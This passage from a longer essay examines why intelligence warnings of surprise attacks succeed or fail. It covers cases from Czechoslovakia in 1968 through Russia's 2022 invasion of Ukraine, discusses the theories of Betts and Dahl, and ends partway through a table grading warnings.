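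That sentence describes a capability, with no date and no judgment on whether Soviet leaders would use their forces. The researchers added that the preparations had taken about two weeks. Forty years later, Johnstone's *CIA clearly warned of Warsaw Pact invasion in 1968* reported this as a warning that an invasion could come two weeks later. A president reading the sentence in a crisis, with less time than a journalist, could make the same mistake.

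The analysts could hardly have said much more about intentions, since by the CIA's account Soviet leaders did not decide to invade until 18 August. The analysts also lacked an American satellite's photographs of aircraft crowded onto airfields and of Soviet vehicles marked with white crosses, because nobody recovered the film until after the invasion.

On 20 August Helms learned that Soviet leaders had broken off their holidays for an urgent meeting in Moscow. He and two senior colleagues concluded from this and the military alert that an invasion was probably about to begin. Helms told President Johnson this in person that day. Johnson replied, "Dick, that Moscow meeting is to talk about us."

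Johnson had a reason to think so. The two governments were due to announce arms talks the next day, and nobody had told Helms. CIA officials had complained in the 1950s that analysts could misread an adversary if they didn't know what their own government was doing. Here, Helms also couldn't answer the president's objection. Had he known about the talks, he could have asked why they would require a military alert across central Europe.

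Soviet troops landed at Prague airport that night. CIA historians find it hard to see how Johnson could have received more warning. That is a fair judgment of the last day, but less so of the summer, when most American analysts still expected the Soviet Union to hold back. Their mistake probably made little difference to Czechoslovakia, because the United States was not going to fight for it. The most Johnson could have done was protest early or postpone the announcement.

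### Iraq and Kuwait, 1990

On 17 July 1990 Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, publicly threatened Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates over their oil production. Within days, American satellites found Iraqi armoured divisions moving towards Kuwait. Charles Allen, then the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, issued a "warning of war" on 25 July. SourceWatch's *Charles E. Allen* quotes an account by Richard Russell, a political scientist, in which Allen put the chance of some kind of military operation above 60 per cent. Allen also wrote that Iraq would soon be able to occupy much of Kuwait.

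Other parts of the intelligence system were more reassuring. A chronology by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), published by FAS, records what the agency itself told people:

| Date | More alarming | More reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 July | A senior DIA officer says that the movement is "not a rehearsal" | A DIA digest considers significant force against Kuwait unlikely |
| 25 July | DIA raises its alert to the second-highest level | An assessment the same day says Iraq is unlikely to use military pressure |
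| 27 July | The senior officer tells Kuwait's ambassador that Iraq is going to invade | The digest reports that tensions are subsiding |
| 1 August | DIA goes to its highest alert and calls an invasion imminent | |

Readers could therefore choose the DIA report that suited them. Kuwait partly stood down its infantry and armour on 26 July, which suggests it preferred the reassuring view.

The senior officer, Pat Lang, argued three days before the invasion that Iraq's force was too large for a bluff, according to notes on *The Commanders*, Bob Woodward's book about the Pentagon. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered this a personal opinion and pointed out that Iraq did not yet have enough munitions and communications in place, or aircraft to support a ground attack. A good indicator list makes people check for steps that an invader could hardly skip, as Powell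 did. But Iraq completed many of these steps in the last day or two before invading, leaving the United States no time to respond.

On 1 August, Allen raised his estimate to at least 70 per cent and drove to the White House to tell Richard Haass, the senior Middle East official there. Iraq invaded within hours. Haass (2015) wrote that most people in the administration had thought Saddam was bluffing to make Kuwait cut its oil output.

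Bruce Riedel, who worked on the Kuwait crisis at the CIA, recalls in the Brookings Institution's *The Kuwait Crisis 25 Years Later* (2015) that the leaders of Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia all told Washington not to worry before Iraq invaded. President Bush decided that they probably understood Saddam Hussein better than US analysts did. The CIA had no agents in Iraq who might have contradicted the Arab leaders. James Baker, the secretary of state, wrote that nobody had expected the attack because no realistic view of Saddam's interests could have predicted it.

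The American response was correspondingly mild. The United States sent tanker aircraft to the Emirates for an exercise on 24 July, and four days later Bush wrote to Saddam that he still wanted better relations.

In *When Will We Listen?*, Mitzel (1997) argues that anyone who read Saddam's speeches should have considered an invasion nearly certain by 17 July. This is too strong, because Mitzel sampled the speeches of a man he already knew had invaded. In April Saddam had threatened to burn half of Israel if it attacked Iraq, and a method that took all his threats literally would have raised alarms about several possible targets. Allen told Mitzel that the speeches had not been a defining part of his own analysis, which rested mainly on the size and position of Iraq's forces.

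### The United States, summer 2001

Intelligence agencies warned repeatedly in the spring and summer of 2001 that al-Qaeda was planning something large. Most reports pointed to targets overseas, and the United States responded there by moving warships out of port in Bahrain and closing or guarding embassies.

On 6 August 2001 the CIA gave President George W. Bush a brief headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It reported activity consistent with preparations for hijackings and about 70 related FBI investigations. The 9/11 Commission counted it as the 36th item about Bin Laden or al-Qaeda in that year's daily briefs, and the first about a possible attack inside the United States. Bush told the commission that he had considered the brief historical. The commission found no sign that he and his senior advisers discussed the threat of a domestic attack again before 11 September.

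The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* uses the August brief as an example of a correct warning that institutions failed to act on. But the brief gave no date or specific target, did not identify the attackers, and recommended nothing. A reader who learned that 70 investigations were under way could reasonably have thought the FBI was dealing with the problem.

Lower-level officials had more specific evidence. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested checking flight schools for al-Qaeda recruits. In August agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had aroused suspicion at a flight school. The CIA had known since early 2000 that two al-Qaeda suspects might enter or had entered the United States, but it did not put them on a watchlist until late August 2001. Both men were among the hijackers. Nobody brought these facts together and gave them to someone who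 could order a search or tighten airport security.

FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) describes critics who accused the agencies of failing to alert policymakers, and others who accused the White House of ignoring the agencies. The journalist John Diamond is closer to the first group. Publishers Weekly's review of his book, *The CIA and the Culture of Failure*, says he thinks the CIA knew an attack was coming but failed to learn its target, timing or perpetrators. Both criticisms have some force. The White House could have pushed the domestic agencies much harder in August, but it would have been asking for the details that a good warning supplies.

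### Israel, 7 October 2023

Unlike American officials in 2001, Israel had obtained a detailed plan of the attack. Its intelligence services called the document "Jericho Wall". The New York Times reported in November 2023 that it ran to about 40 pages and that Israel had held it for more than a year. It described a rocket barrage, drones to disable the cameras and automatic guns on the border, and gunmen crossing on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. The plan contained no date, and senior officers considered it beyond Hamas's abilities.

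In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, reported that Hamas had held a day-long exercise that closely matched its plan to attack Israel. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised her work but called the scenario "totally imaginative". She replied, "It is a plan designed to start a war." Young conscripts who watched the border cameras also reported unusual training and later said that their superiors had dismissed their reports.

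The Israeli army's inquiries into the October 2023 attack, published in February 2025, found that commanders had believed Hamas was deterred and more interested in governing Gaza than in fighting. The army had prepared for an incursion at up to eight points on the border, but the attackers used more than 60 routes. Hamas had also come close to attacking three times before. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, reported in March 2025 that it had received versions of Hamas's plan in 2018 and 2022, but had never made the plan a scenario for its forces to prepare for.

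The night before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, its members activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Shin Bet warned in an alert that this and other signs might point to an offensive. The army's chief of staff consulted senior officers by telephone before dawn, and the head of Shin Bet went to the agency's headquarters. But Hamas had activated such cards before without attacking, and other signs seemed reassuring. Officials also worried that a visible alert might expose an intelligence source or provoke fighting by mistake. Shin Bet sent a small team south, enough to counter a limited raid, and the army planned to look at the evidence again in the morning. The attack began at 6.29 a.m. Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

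In November 2025 a panel of former officers led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, finished reviewing the army's inquiries. It concluded that the army had exceptional intelligence but still failed to give warning.

That conclusion puts the main break at the second link, because senior officers did not understand the intelligence they had. It also complicates the common claim that Israel's leaders ignored a warning. Prime Minister Netanyahu's office says he never saw Jericho Wall and that nobody called him that night until the attack had begun. By Grabo's definition, the generals received a warning from their analysts but the prime minister received none. However, the army's inquiries did not examine politicians' decisions. Shin Bet did blame the government's policy of buying quiet, which had let Hamas grow stronger, and Netanyahu's allies rejected its report. Through 2025 his government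 resisted calls for an independent state commission, which could have tested both accounts.

### Betts: why failures are inevitable

The political scientist Richard Betts gave the best-known explanation for such cases in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He argued that in the most famous intelligence failures, decision-makers made the crucial mistakes most often, analysts occasionally, and collectors seldom. He described intelligence failure as "political and psychological more often than organizational".

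Betts starts from the ambiguity of the evidence. Leaders are busy and already have strong beliefs, and they can easily interpret ambiguous evidence to fit them. Analysts may mislead leaders if they remove the ambiguity, but leaving it in gives leaders little reason to change their minds.

Betts then argues that each obvious remedy causes a new problem. If analysts always assume the worst, governments waste money and stop listening. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate, colleagues come to treat the objections as a ritual. If leaders hear more competing views, they can pick the one they already hold, as readers of DIA's reports could in July 1990. He concludes that some failures are inevitable and that governments should prepare to survive them.

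Iraq is a later example of a remedy that caused trouble. According to the Wilson Center, Diamond argued that the CIA's mistakes before the 2003 war were partly an overcorrection. The agency had underestimated Iraq's covert weapons programmes before 1991, and it then wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons that did not exist.

Betts is persuasive on the limits of reform, but his claim about who makes the mistakes depends on which cases become famous. If nobody collects evidence, historians have no ignored memorandum to find. Well-documented cases will therefore make leaders look worse than the average failure would. The people who write the histories also have an interest in who gets blamed. Robert Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails*, notes that politicians gain when the public blames the agencies. The agencies gain when the public blames the politicians, and the CIA and DIA produced much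 of the evidence on 1968 and 1990.

Calling failure "inevitable" is also a weak claim, since one failure in a century would make it true. A government needs to know how often warning fails and whether anything lowers the rate.

### Dahl: what successful warnings have in common

Erik Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, studied successes as well as failures in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, and terrorist attacks with plots that the authorities had stopped. He found that general strategic warnings were often available before disasters but rarely prompted anyone to act. The successes had both precise, tactical warning and leaders who were receptive to it.

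Before the Battle of Midway, American codebreakers worked out where and roughly when Japan would attack. To confirm the target, they had the base at Midway broadcast that it was short of fresh water. The Japanese then reported in a message that "AF", their code name for the target, was short of water. Some officials in Washington doubted the intelligence officers, but Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted them and placed his carriers to ambush the Japanese fleet.

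The five cases of surprise compare with this as follows:

| Case | Main break | What the warning specified | Receptive leaders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | Understanding and belief | What would make China fight, but no date | No |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Belief | Probable invasion, on the last day | No |
| Kuwait, 1990 | Clear statement and belief | Place and probability; timing only on the last day | No |
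| United States, 2001 | Delivery and action | Attacker and country, but no specific target or date | Overseas more than at home |
| Israel, 2023 | Understanding | Method in detail, but no date | No |

The table fits Dahl's theory but does not confirm it. People usually judge whether a leader was receptive after learning what the leader did, so a failure to act almost automatically counts as poor receptivity. Dahl reduces this problem by tracing receptivity to two earlier beliefs, that the threat is serious and that the intelligence service deserves trust, which can in principle be measured before a crisis. His counts of foiled plots are easier to collect for small groups that police informants can join than for armies.

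The most precise warnings can also come too late to be much use, as they did in 1968 and 1990, when they arrived on the last day. Nimitz could act on a few weeks' notice because his carriers already existed and were near enough to move. A government that needs six months to train reservists has to start before it knows the date of the attack.

Betts and Dahl disagree less than they seem to. Some warnings will always fail, as Betts says, but better tactical intelligence and more trust could still make failures rarer. They differ on how to spend any new money. Dahl would put more of it into sources that can supply details, while Betts's argument favours defences that work even if no warning comes.

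### What the warning looks like from the leader's chair

Leaders who hesitate often have reasons that analysts don't have to consider. Suppose an invasion would cost State B 100 units of damage if its army stayed at home and 40 if it had mobilised. Mobilising costs 3 units in wages and lost work. If *p* is the probability of invasion, State B should mobilise when:

100*p* > 3 + 40*p*

This is true whenever *p* is above 5 per cent. Now suppose the minister thinks that mobilising would frighten State A and make an invasion 10 percentage points more likely. The right-hand side becomes 3 + 40(*p* + 0.1), and the threshold rises to about 12 per cent. An estimate of 9 per cent would justify mobilising for a minister who dismisses the risk of provocation, but not for one who takes it seriously. To settle the matter, analysts would need to discuss how State A is likely to react rather than repeat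 their estimate.

Stalin's fear of provocation helped to ruin the Soviet army in 1941, but such fear is not always foolish. In the summer of 1990, most of America's allies privately worried that Washington would overreact to Saddam. In Korea, by contrast, the danger of provocation came from ignoring the warning, because China had threatened to resist the American advance. To heed the warning, Truman would have had to stop an army that seemed to be winning.

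Earlier false alarms can also lead leaders to discount a warning. Israel had mobilised at great expense in the spring of 1973 and seen no attack, and Allen had warned in early 1990 of an imminent Soviet crackdown in Lithuania that did not come. If State B mobilises at a 5 per cent chance of attack, most of its mobilisations will turn out to be unnecessary even if its analysts are good. But if they say 60 per cent on five separate occasions and nothing happens, the minister should start to discount what they say, because the chance of this would be only about 1 per cent (0.4⁵) if their figures were right. Someone has to keep a record of the probabilities to tell these situations apart.

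Leaders' strongest defence for not acting on a warning is that it was too vague. A minister can do little with a statement that State A could invade if its leaders chose to. The defence is weaker when easy precautions were available. If the burden of alerting a few troops is 0.3 on some scale, and the alert would prevent damage of 15 on the same scale, it is worth doing whenever the probability of attack is above 2 per cent. On the night of 6 October 2023, Israel's generals could have put the troops along the border on alert without mobilising the country, though this might have exposed their source.

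Policymakers may not act on even a clear warning if they don't know what to do about it. In October 1990, an American national intelligence estimate said that "Yugoslavia will cease to function as a federal state within one year". *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton and Miles, 2015) examines why policymakers ignored it. Washington was occupied with Kuwait and the decline of the Soviet Union at the time. The estimate also said that economic reform would not prevent the break-up, so even officials who believed it had no obvious next step.

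## Why did the warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine succeed, and where did it fall short?

In the autumn of 2021, President Biden and his senior advisers accepted a warning that Russia would probably invade Ukraine. Unlike the officials who read the Yugoslavia estimate in 1990, they found ways to act on it. They had about four months, which they used to plan sanctions, send weapons and argue with sceptical allies. They were right about the invasion, but they did not prevent it and badly misjudged how the war would go.

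### From the first build-up to the invasion

Russia moved large forces towards Ukraine's border in April 2021, up to 80,000 troops by Ukrainian estimates. Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, thought President Putin was considering military action, possibly a limited incursion. After Biden met Putin in Geneva in June, the White House thought it had defused the crisis, according to *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College history.

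In July 2021 Putin published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians belonged to one nation. In September Russia held its Zapad exercise with Belarus, and analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) noticed its unusual size and mix of forces. Important units then stayed in Belarus with large stocks of ammunition (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024, *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*).

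In mid-October, Biden's advisers used intercepted messages, human sources and satellite images to brief him on a Russian plan to attack Ukraine on several fronts that winter. Under the plan, two forces would take Kyiv from the north within days, and Russian military intelligence would get rid of President Zelensky and install a friendly government. Some officials in the administration still thought Russia was only trying to intimidate Ukraine.

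At a summit in Rome at the end of October, Biden told the French, German, Italian and British leaders about the intelligence. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. By early November, 90,000 Russian troops were near the border again, according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022). Biden sent William Burns, the CIA's director, to Moscow to tell Putin what the United States could see and warn him of the consequences of an invasion. Burns came home believing that Putin had already decided to attack. The official position was more cautious. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in December that Putin had not yet decided.

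Haines briefed the ambassadors of all 30 NATO countries in mid-November, and several doubted her. On 12 January Burns went to Kyiv and told Zelensky that Russia planned to seize Hostomel airport, north-west of the capital, and fly in troops. On 10 February the agencies told the White House to expect an attack around the 16th or 17th. The next day Sullivan told Americans to leave Ukraine. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Biden said on 18 February he was convinced Putin had decided to invade.

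Russia recognised two separatist regions of Ukraine as independent on 21 February. The next evening, senior officials in Washington learned that the invasion was about to start. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, happened to be in the State Department building, and an official got a warning cleared for him in 15 minutes. Kuleba later said the Americans had told him which units would attack, what their targets were and in what order. Russia invaded at four in the morning on 24 February.

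### Troops, secret plans and Putin's essay

Anyone could follow much of the build-up through commercial satellite images and social media. Russia did little to conceal it, as The Intercept (2022) noted. But troops massed at a border are nearly as consistent with coercion as with invasion, which was the difficulty State B's analysts faced.

Field hospitals and blood supplies were better evidence. On 28 January US officials disclosed that Russia was building the hospitals and stockpiling blood near Ukraine. Most outsiders learned about the blood from these officials, so this indication had been secret until then. As in State B's case, the blood was stronger evidence against an exercise than against a bluff.

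The secret evidence about Russia's plans did more to distinguish an invasion from a bluff. US officials said they had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership and obtained "extraordinary detail". Former intelligence officials told The Intercept that they doubted the United States could read Putin's messages. They thought it more likely that the plan leaked as more Russian officials had to know about it.

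The warning may have relied partly on sources that took years to build. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the CIA helped rebuild Ukraine's military intelligence service and set up 12 secret bases near the Russian border, which gathered intelligence and intercepted Russian communications. Public accounts don't reveal which source supplied the war plan, so it is hard to say how much this partnership contributed to the warning.

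Bick and Potter (2026), in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, judge that US agencies concluded Russia intended to invade only after they had specific intelligence on Moscow's plans. Putin's July 2021 essay had alarmed analysts and policymakers without convincing them that an invasion was imminent. Bick and Potter think analysts should give more weight to what leaders say about their aims, especially when they repeat it for years. Putin had threatened to use force over Ukraine long before 2021.

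They accept that leaders' statements are much less useful for predicting timing or methods. Days before the invasion, Putin told Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that he would pull troops back. They advise separating a leader's consistent long-term aims from his assurances about the next few weeks.

This is sensible, but their examples have the same weakness as the argument that Saddam Hussein's speeches made his invasion of Kuwait nearly certain. They chose leaders who had acted on their words, or who they fear will. A proper test would also count repeated threats that were never carried out. Until someone does that, an essay like Putin's is a good reason to raise the prior probability of war and watch more closely, but it is weak evidence for predicting the month when war will start.

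Bick and Potter's judgment also implies that indicator lists deserve only limited credit for the warning. The visible preparations started the inquiry. When DIA staff told General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, how odd the Zapad exercise looked, he asked for more detail and then wanted the other agencies to discuss it. But the preparations alone did not show whether Putin was bluffing.

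A hypothetical example shows how much the secret evidence could matter. Suppose officials start with a 10 per cent chance of a full invasion, and the build-up triples the odds, raising the chance to 25 per cent. If they then see a stolen war plan and give it a likelihood ratio of 20, they reach 87 per cent. An ally who has seen the same build-up but distrusts the report of the plan might give it a ratio of 2 and reach only 40 per cent.

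People who already thought an invasion was more likely needed less secret evidence to expect one. Estonia's foreign intelligence service warned publicly that Russia would be ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February. Several researchers at German think tanks and universities also gave accurate warnings without access to classified material. An indicator list can therefore be enough to persuade someone who already considers an attack plausible, but it is much less likely to persuade someone who thinks attacking would be mad.

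### Why French, German and Ukrainian leaders disagreed

Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues interviewed 44 senior officials at NATO headquarters and in five member countries for *Blinded by Bias* (2025). They found that mainly the United States, its closest English-speaking intelligence partners and the countries near Russia had thought a full invasion likely. The interviews took place after the invasion, so officials may have made their earlier reasoning sound better than it was, but many of their admissions are embarrassing, which makes them easier to believe.

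French officials did not lack information about the troops. In *Diplomacy at All Costs*, the study's chapter on France, a diplomat says French military intelligence had "seen exactly the same thing" as the Americans. What the French could not establish for themselves was Putin's intention, and they had several reasons to doubt the American account of it:

- The United States and Britain had been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and one French officer suspected the Americans of pushing Europe into something aggressive.
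- The Russian force looked too small to occupy a country as large as Ukraine.
- Russia had already gained a good deal by threats and covert action, at far less cost than a war.
- Ukraine's own leaders said they did not expect a large invasion.

France was also mediating between Russia and Ukraine, which led its diplomats to see Russian pressure as bargaining. Its intelligence services had focused for years on terrorism in Africa. Several officials feared that arming Ukraine would do little to help it resist and would give Putin a reason to attack.

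General Thierry Burkhard, France's top military officer, said afterwards that his services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost". They were right about the cost, but they wrongly assumed that Putin had made the same calculation.

Another weakness of the French assessment was that analysts kept their conclusion after reversing one of their main reasons for it. At first, they thought that Russian forces were not ready for a major war. After new American and British intelligence arrived in January, they thought Russia could control Ukraine within days, but they still considered an invasion unlikely because Russia would lose too much. When analysts reverse a main reason like this, someone should ask what evidence could change their conclusion.

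German officials mostly saw the build-up as coercion. A senior official quoted in *A Friendship Betrayed*, the chapter on Germany, remembers thinking that Putin's essay was "historical nonsense". The official recalls that everyone later agreed Putin looked ready to attack, but thought he would have to be crazy to do it. German governments had believed for decades that trade and dialogue would make Russia a more responsible neighbour. In 2020 Germany bought more than half of its natural gas from Russia, and an industrial lobby wanted that trade to continue.

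Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January that Russia was prepared to attack but had not yet decided to. That was close to what American officials had been saying. But shortly before Russia invaded, he reportedly told Burns that it would not. Kahl was in Kyiv for talks when the invasion began, and German special forces reportedly had to get him out.

Zelensky was in a harder position than either ally. He told the Americans that their information was not specific enough, and that if the danger was so urgent, they should have sent better weapons much earlier. Talk of war was already frightening investors, at an estimated cost of more than $15 billion, and he feared that a public alarm would make people flee the country. A full mobilisation might also have let Putin claim that Ukraine was provoking a fight.

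These were reasons for keeping quiet, but a leader can prepare in private while reassuring the public, and Ukraine did some of this. Its intelligence services made contingency plans, and its military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, publicly predicted an attack in January or February. But an adviser close to Zelensky said he believed until the last moment that Putin was bluffing. The commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilise faster but met political resistance.

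Ukrainian planners also expected the main attack in the Donbas, in the east, where Ukraine had been fighting since 2014. They thought the terrain north of Kyiv was unsuitable for an offensive and that the troops gathering there were a diversion. As a result, Russian forces in the north outnumbered the defenders by about 12 to 1 at the start, according to Gustafson and colleagues. Burns had described the threat to Kyiv and Hostomel six weeks earlier, so Ukraine had this warning but did not make full use of it.

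American secrecy made all these doubts harder to overcome. Allies asked for more proof, which was reasonable after the faulty intelligence on Iraq in 2003, but the United States held back raw intelligence to protect its sources. Officials had also suggested 20 January and then 16 February as possible invasion dates. Kahl later observed that the Americans and British got the timing right after getting it wrong on earlier occasions. An error of a few days matters little for strategic warning, but sceptics had another reason to wait each time a suggested date passed without an invasion.

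### Planning before everyone agreed

In November 2021 the White House set up a "tiger team" of experts from several agencies. The team wrote scenarios ranging from a show of force to the occupation of most of Ukraine, then worked out how the United States might respond over the first two weeks of an invasion. It also considered refugees, cyberattacks and what would happen if Russia cut off Europe's gas. When Russia attacked, officials therefore had prepared options, which leaders in many earlier cases had lacked.

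Sullivan offered the doubtful allies a similar approach. According to LRT's *‘Only Brits and Balts were onboard’* (2022), which drew on a Washington Post investigation, he told them that the United States would take diplomacy seriously if they took planning seriously. Allies could then start preparing without accepting the American estimate. This was probably the most useful idea of the episode. Arguing about the exact chance of a major war wastes time, because someone who puts it at 40 per cent, or even 10, has good reason to plan for it.

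The administration also made some of its intelligence public. Planners chose what they wanted to release, and intelligence experts decided what they could declassify without exposing a source. The main disclosures were:

| Date | What US officials disclosed |
|---|---|
| 3 December | A Russian plan for an offensive on several fronts with up to 175,000 troops |
| 14 January | Operatives ready to stage an attack on Russian speakers and blame Ukraine |
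| 20 January | Russian recruitment of Ukrainian politicians to take over the government |
| 28 January | Field hospitals and blood supplies near the border |
| 3 February | A plan for a fake video of a massacre, with corpses and actors playing mourners |
| 16 February | About 7,000 extra troops near Ukraine, although Russia had announced a withdrawal |

Gustafson and colleagues call this "prebuttal", which means answering a false story before anyone tells it. NDU Press (2023) describes it as an attempt to regain the initiative in an information war that the United States had largely ceded to Russia. Commercial satellites helped because journalists could use their images to check some of the claims about troops, but they had no similar way to check the claim about the video.

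The warning improved readiness. In December the United States sent a team to Kyiv to find Russian malware in transport and military networks. In January it opened a secure line between Ukraine's military and the American command in Germany. The intelligence also strengthened the case in London and Washington for sending anti-tank missiles and other weapons before the invasion. In early February Biden moved about 3,000 troops to or within Europe to reassure NATO members.

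The warning's contribution to allied unity is harder to judge. Burns said allied leaders had told him that the credibility of US intelligence held the alliance together, and the months of planning must have made sanctions easier to agree on. But the invasion did more than any briefing to end the allies' disagreement. If Russia had not invaded, France and Germany might have gone on disagreeing with the United States for months.

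The disclosures also spoiled some of Russia's pretexts. After 3 February, viewers of a massacre video would already have been warned to expect a fake. Russia still accused Ukraine of a car bombing and of preparing a radioactive incident, but these claims won little support in the West. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, argued that calling Putin out in public had delayed the invasion. That is possible, but Blinken had helped run the campaign, and nobody has produced evidence from the Russian side that it changed the date.

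Neither the disclosures nor the private warnings deterred Putin. The threat behind them was mostly economic, since Biden had said early on that the United States would not fight Russia over Ukraine. A French diplomat called this an "inappropriate mix", because the Americans were saying that an invasion was coming but that they would not respond militarily. Avoiding a war between nuclear powers was a good reason for that limit, but the limit means that the failure of deterrence reflects the threatened punishment more than the quality of the warning.

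Gustafson and colleagues conclude that releasing intelligence can never be part of a strategy to deter an attack. One failure cannot support such a broad claim, and a 2023 case suggests otherwise. The White House disclosed a Serbian build-up near Kosovo, including tanks and advanced artillery, and Time reports that the troops began pulling back within days. European governments had also put pressure on Serbia, and Britain had announced more troops for Kosovo. Disclosure may therefore work better when it comes with a military response and the other side has less at stake.

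The method has drawbacks even when it works. Every release gives the adversary a hint about who or what the United States is watching, as the satellite pictures shown to India did in 1995. Governments may also become careless. Gustafson and colleagues quote an official who said of later disclosures that the intelligence did not have to be "solid", because getting ahead of Putin mattered more. A few false alarms of that kind would destroy the trust gained from the correct warning.

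### The war they expected

The agencies that predicted the invasion expected Ukraine to lose quickly. Milley and his colleagues thought Kyiv would fall. Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, remembers being told that Russia would conquer the country in four or five days. American officials reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky.

US officials also expected far fewer Russian losses than occurred. Before the war, they told journalists that an invasion might kill 3,000 to 10,000 Russian soldiers. By August 2023, they put Russian casualties at about 300,000, including 120,000 dead, in a war that had already lasted much longer than they had forecast.

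Analysts could count tanks more easily than they could judge morale, training or the quality of command. Russia's successes in Crimea and Syria had made its army look better than it was, since neither campaign resembled an invasion of a large country that fought back. The collapse of Afghanistan's government in August 2021 may also have made analysts doubt that another American partner would fight. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, DIA's director, questioned Ukrainians' will to resist and later called this "a bad assessment". Leaked documents suggest that US intelligence knew more about Russia's forces than about Ukraine's.

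In February, before the invasion, American analysts were puzzled to find that Russian field commanders had not received the war plan and that many soldiers did not know they were about to fight. This secrecy made the invasion harder to predict. It also kept the army from preparing properly, though that is easier to see now than it was then.

Overrating Russia's military may even have helped the Americans predict the attack. US intelligence in October 2021 indicated that Russian leaders thought they could take Kyiv in 72 hours, and a war that short would be tempting. French analysts expected a ruinous war, so they found it harder to imagine anyone starting one. Analysts therefore need to estimate separately how the war would go and how the attacker thinks it would go, because only the second bears directly on whether he will attack.

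The initial estimate that Russia would win easily affected what other countries did. A French officer explained that his colleagues had not considered sending weapons because they thought Russia would easily control Ukraine. Critics of Britain and the United States argue that they too could have sent more weapons, and sooner. An indicator list for the invasion would not have exposed this mistake, because it covers the attacker's preparations and not how well the defender will fight.

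## How good is the record of warning, and how can it be judged?

The warning about Ukraine is unusual because the public knows so much about it. Most well-known cases are disasters, such as Pearl Harbor, Korea in 1950 and Israel in 1973. Governments hold inquiries into failures and open the files, while successes are less visible and often stay secret, as Ikani (2025) points out in *Beyond the Binary*. Judging by the well-known cases alone would therefore exaggerate how often warning fails.

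A fair count also needs the occasions when analysts correctly raised no alarm, which hardly anyone records. Suppose State B's neighbours massed troops 200 times in 40 years and attacked after four of them. Its analysts warned of three of the attacks and raised ten false alarms. They were right 189 times out of 200, though histories would mostly cover the attack they missed. Analysts who never warned would have been right 196 times. The share of correct calls is therefore a poor measure too, and a service needs separate figures for missed attacks and false alarms.

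Even those figures can mislead, because a warning may prevent the event. State B's analysts might foresee all ten attacks that State A plans. If State B mobilises each time and State A calls off six attacks in response, the record shows four correct warnings and six false alarms. The same analysts would have a perfect record if State B ignored every warning and all ten attacks happened. Ikani quotes Mary McCarthy's version of this paradox, that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms".

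Showing that a warning prevented an attack requires evidence from the other side that its leaders had meant to attack and changed their minds because of the response to the warning.

### Poland, 1980 and 1981

In August 1980, strikes in Poland led to the creation of Solidarity, an independent trade union that soon had millions of members. Soviet troops had crushed earlier challenges to Communist rule in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. In late August, a commission of Soviet leaders proposed readying four divisions for possible use in Poland.

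By early December, American intelligence could see Soviet forces preparing. Ryszard Kukliński, a Polish staff officer who spied for the CIA, reported a plan for 18 Soviet, East German and Czechoslovak divisions to enter Poland under cover of an exercise. The CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, warned President Carter that Soviet forces were getting ready to intervene, but said he did not know whether their leaders had decided to do so. Carter publicly warned the Soviet Union against intervening. On 5 December, Poland's party leader, Stanisław Kania, told the other Warsaw Pact leaders in Moscow that an intervention would provoke a national uprising. The forces did not intervene then or the following spring, when large exercises revived fears that they would.

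A simple tally would record a false alarm, although the preparations Turner described were real and he had not said that an invasion was certain. Soviet leaders may have intended to invade until Kania or Carter dissuaded them. They may instead have been trying to frighten the Polish government into suppressing Solidarity itself, or they may not have decided. Records of a Politburo meeting on 10 December 1981 show that they had ruled out sending troops by then, but these records are much weaker evidence of what they intended a year earlier.

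The outcome alone can't settle who judged the danger best. Suppose one analyst had put the chance of invasion at 40 per cent and another at 10 per cent. The first would have given the actual result, no invasion, a 60 per cent chance, and the second 90 per cent. The result therefore favours the second analyst by a ratio of only 1.5, which is too little to justify promoting one and ignoring the other.

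On 13 December 1981 the Polish government declared martial law and arrested thousands of Solidarity's members. Kukliński had given the CIA plans for this before he escaped from Poland in November, but the crackdown still surprised officials in Washington, who had mostly worried about a Soviet invasion. The invasion warnings were arguably a false alarm, and the failure to expect martial law was more clearly a miss. Scoring only the invasion warnings would leave out that miss.

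### Grading parts of a warning

Ikani wants to replace the division into success and failure with grades on three dimensions. The analytical dimension covers whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time. The process dimension covers whether the warning reached the right people, and the political dimension covers whether those people took it seriously and considered acting. Each dimension has five grades: full success, near success, moderate success/failure, significant failure and complete failure.

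For a warning to succeed fully, leaders must receive it while it is still useful, accept it, understand what it is about, and realise that they are responsible for considering a response. They do not have to prevent the event. This is close to Proctor's standard of bringing a leader to a point of decision.

Ikani graded the first three cases in this table. The last two rows apply the same scale to Ukraine and to the Hamas attack.

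| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, COVID-19 | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| United States, Russian election interference, 2016 | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
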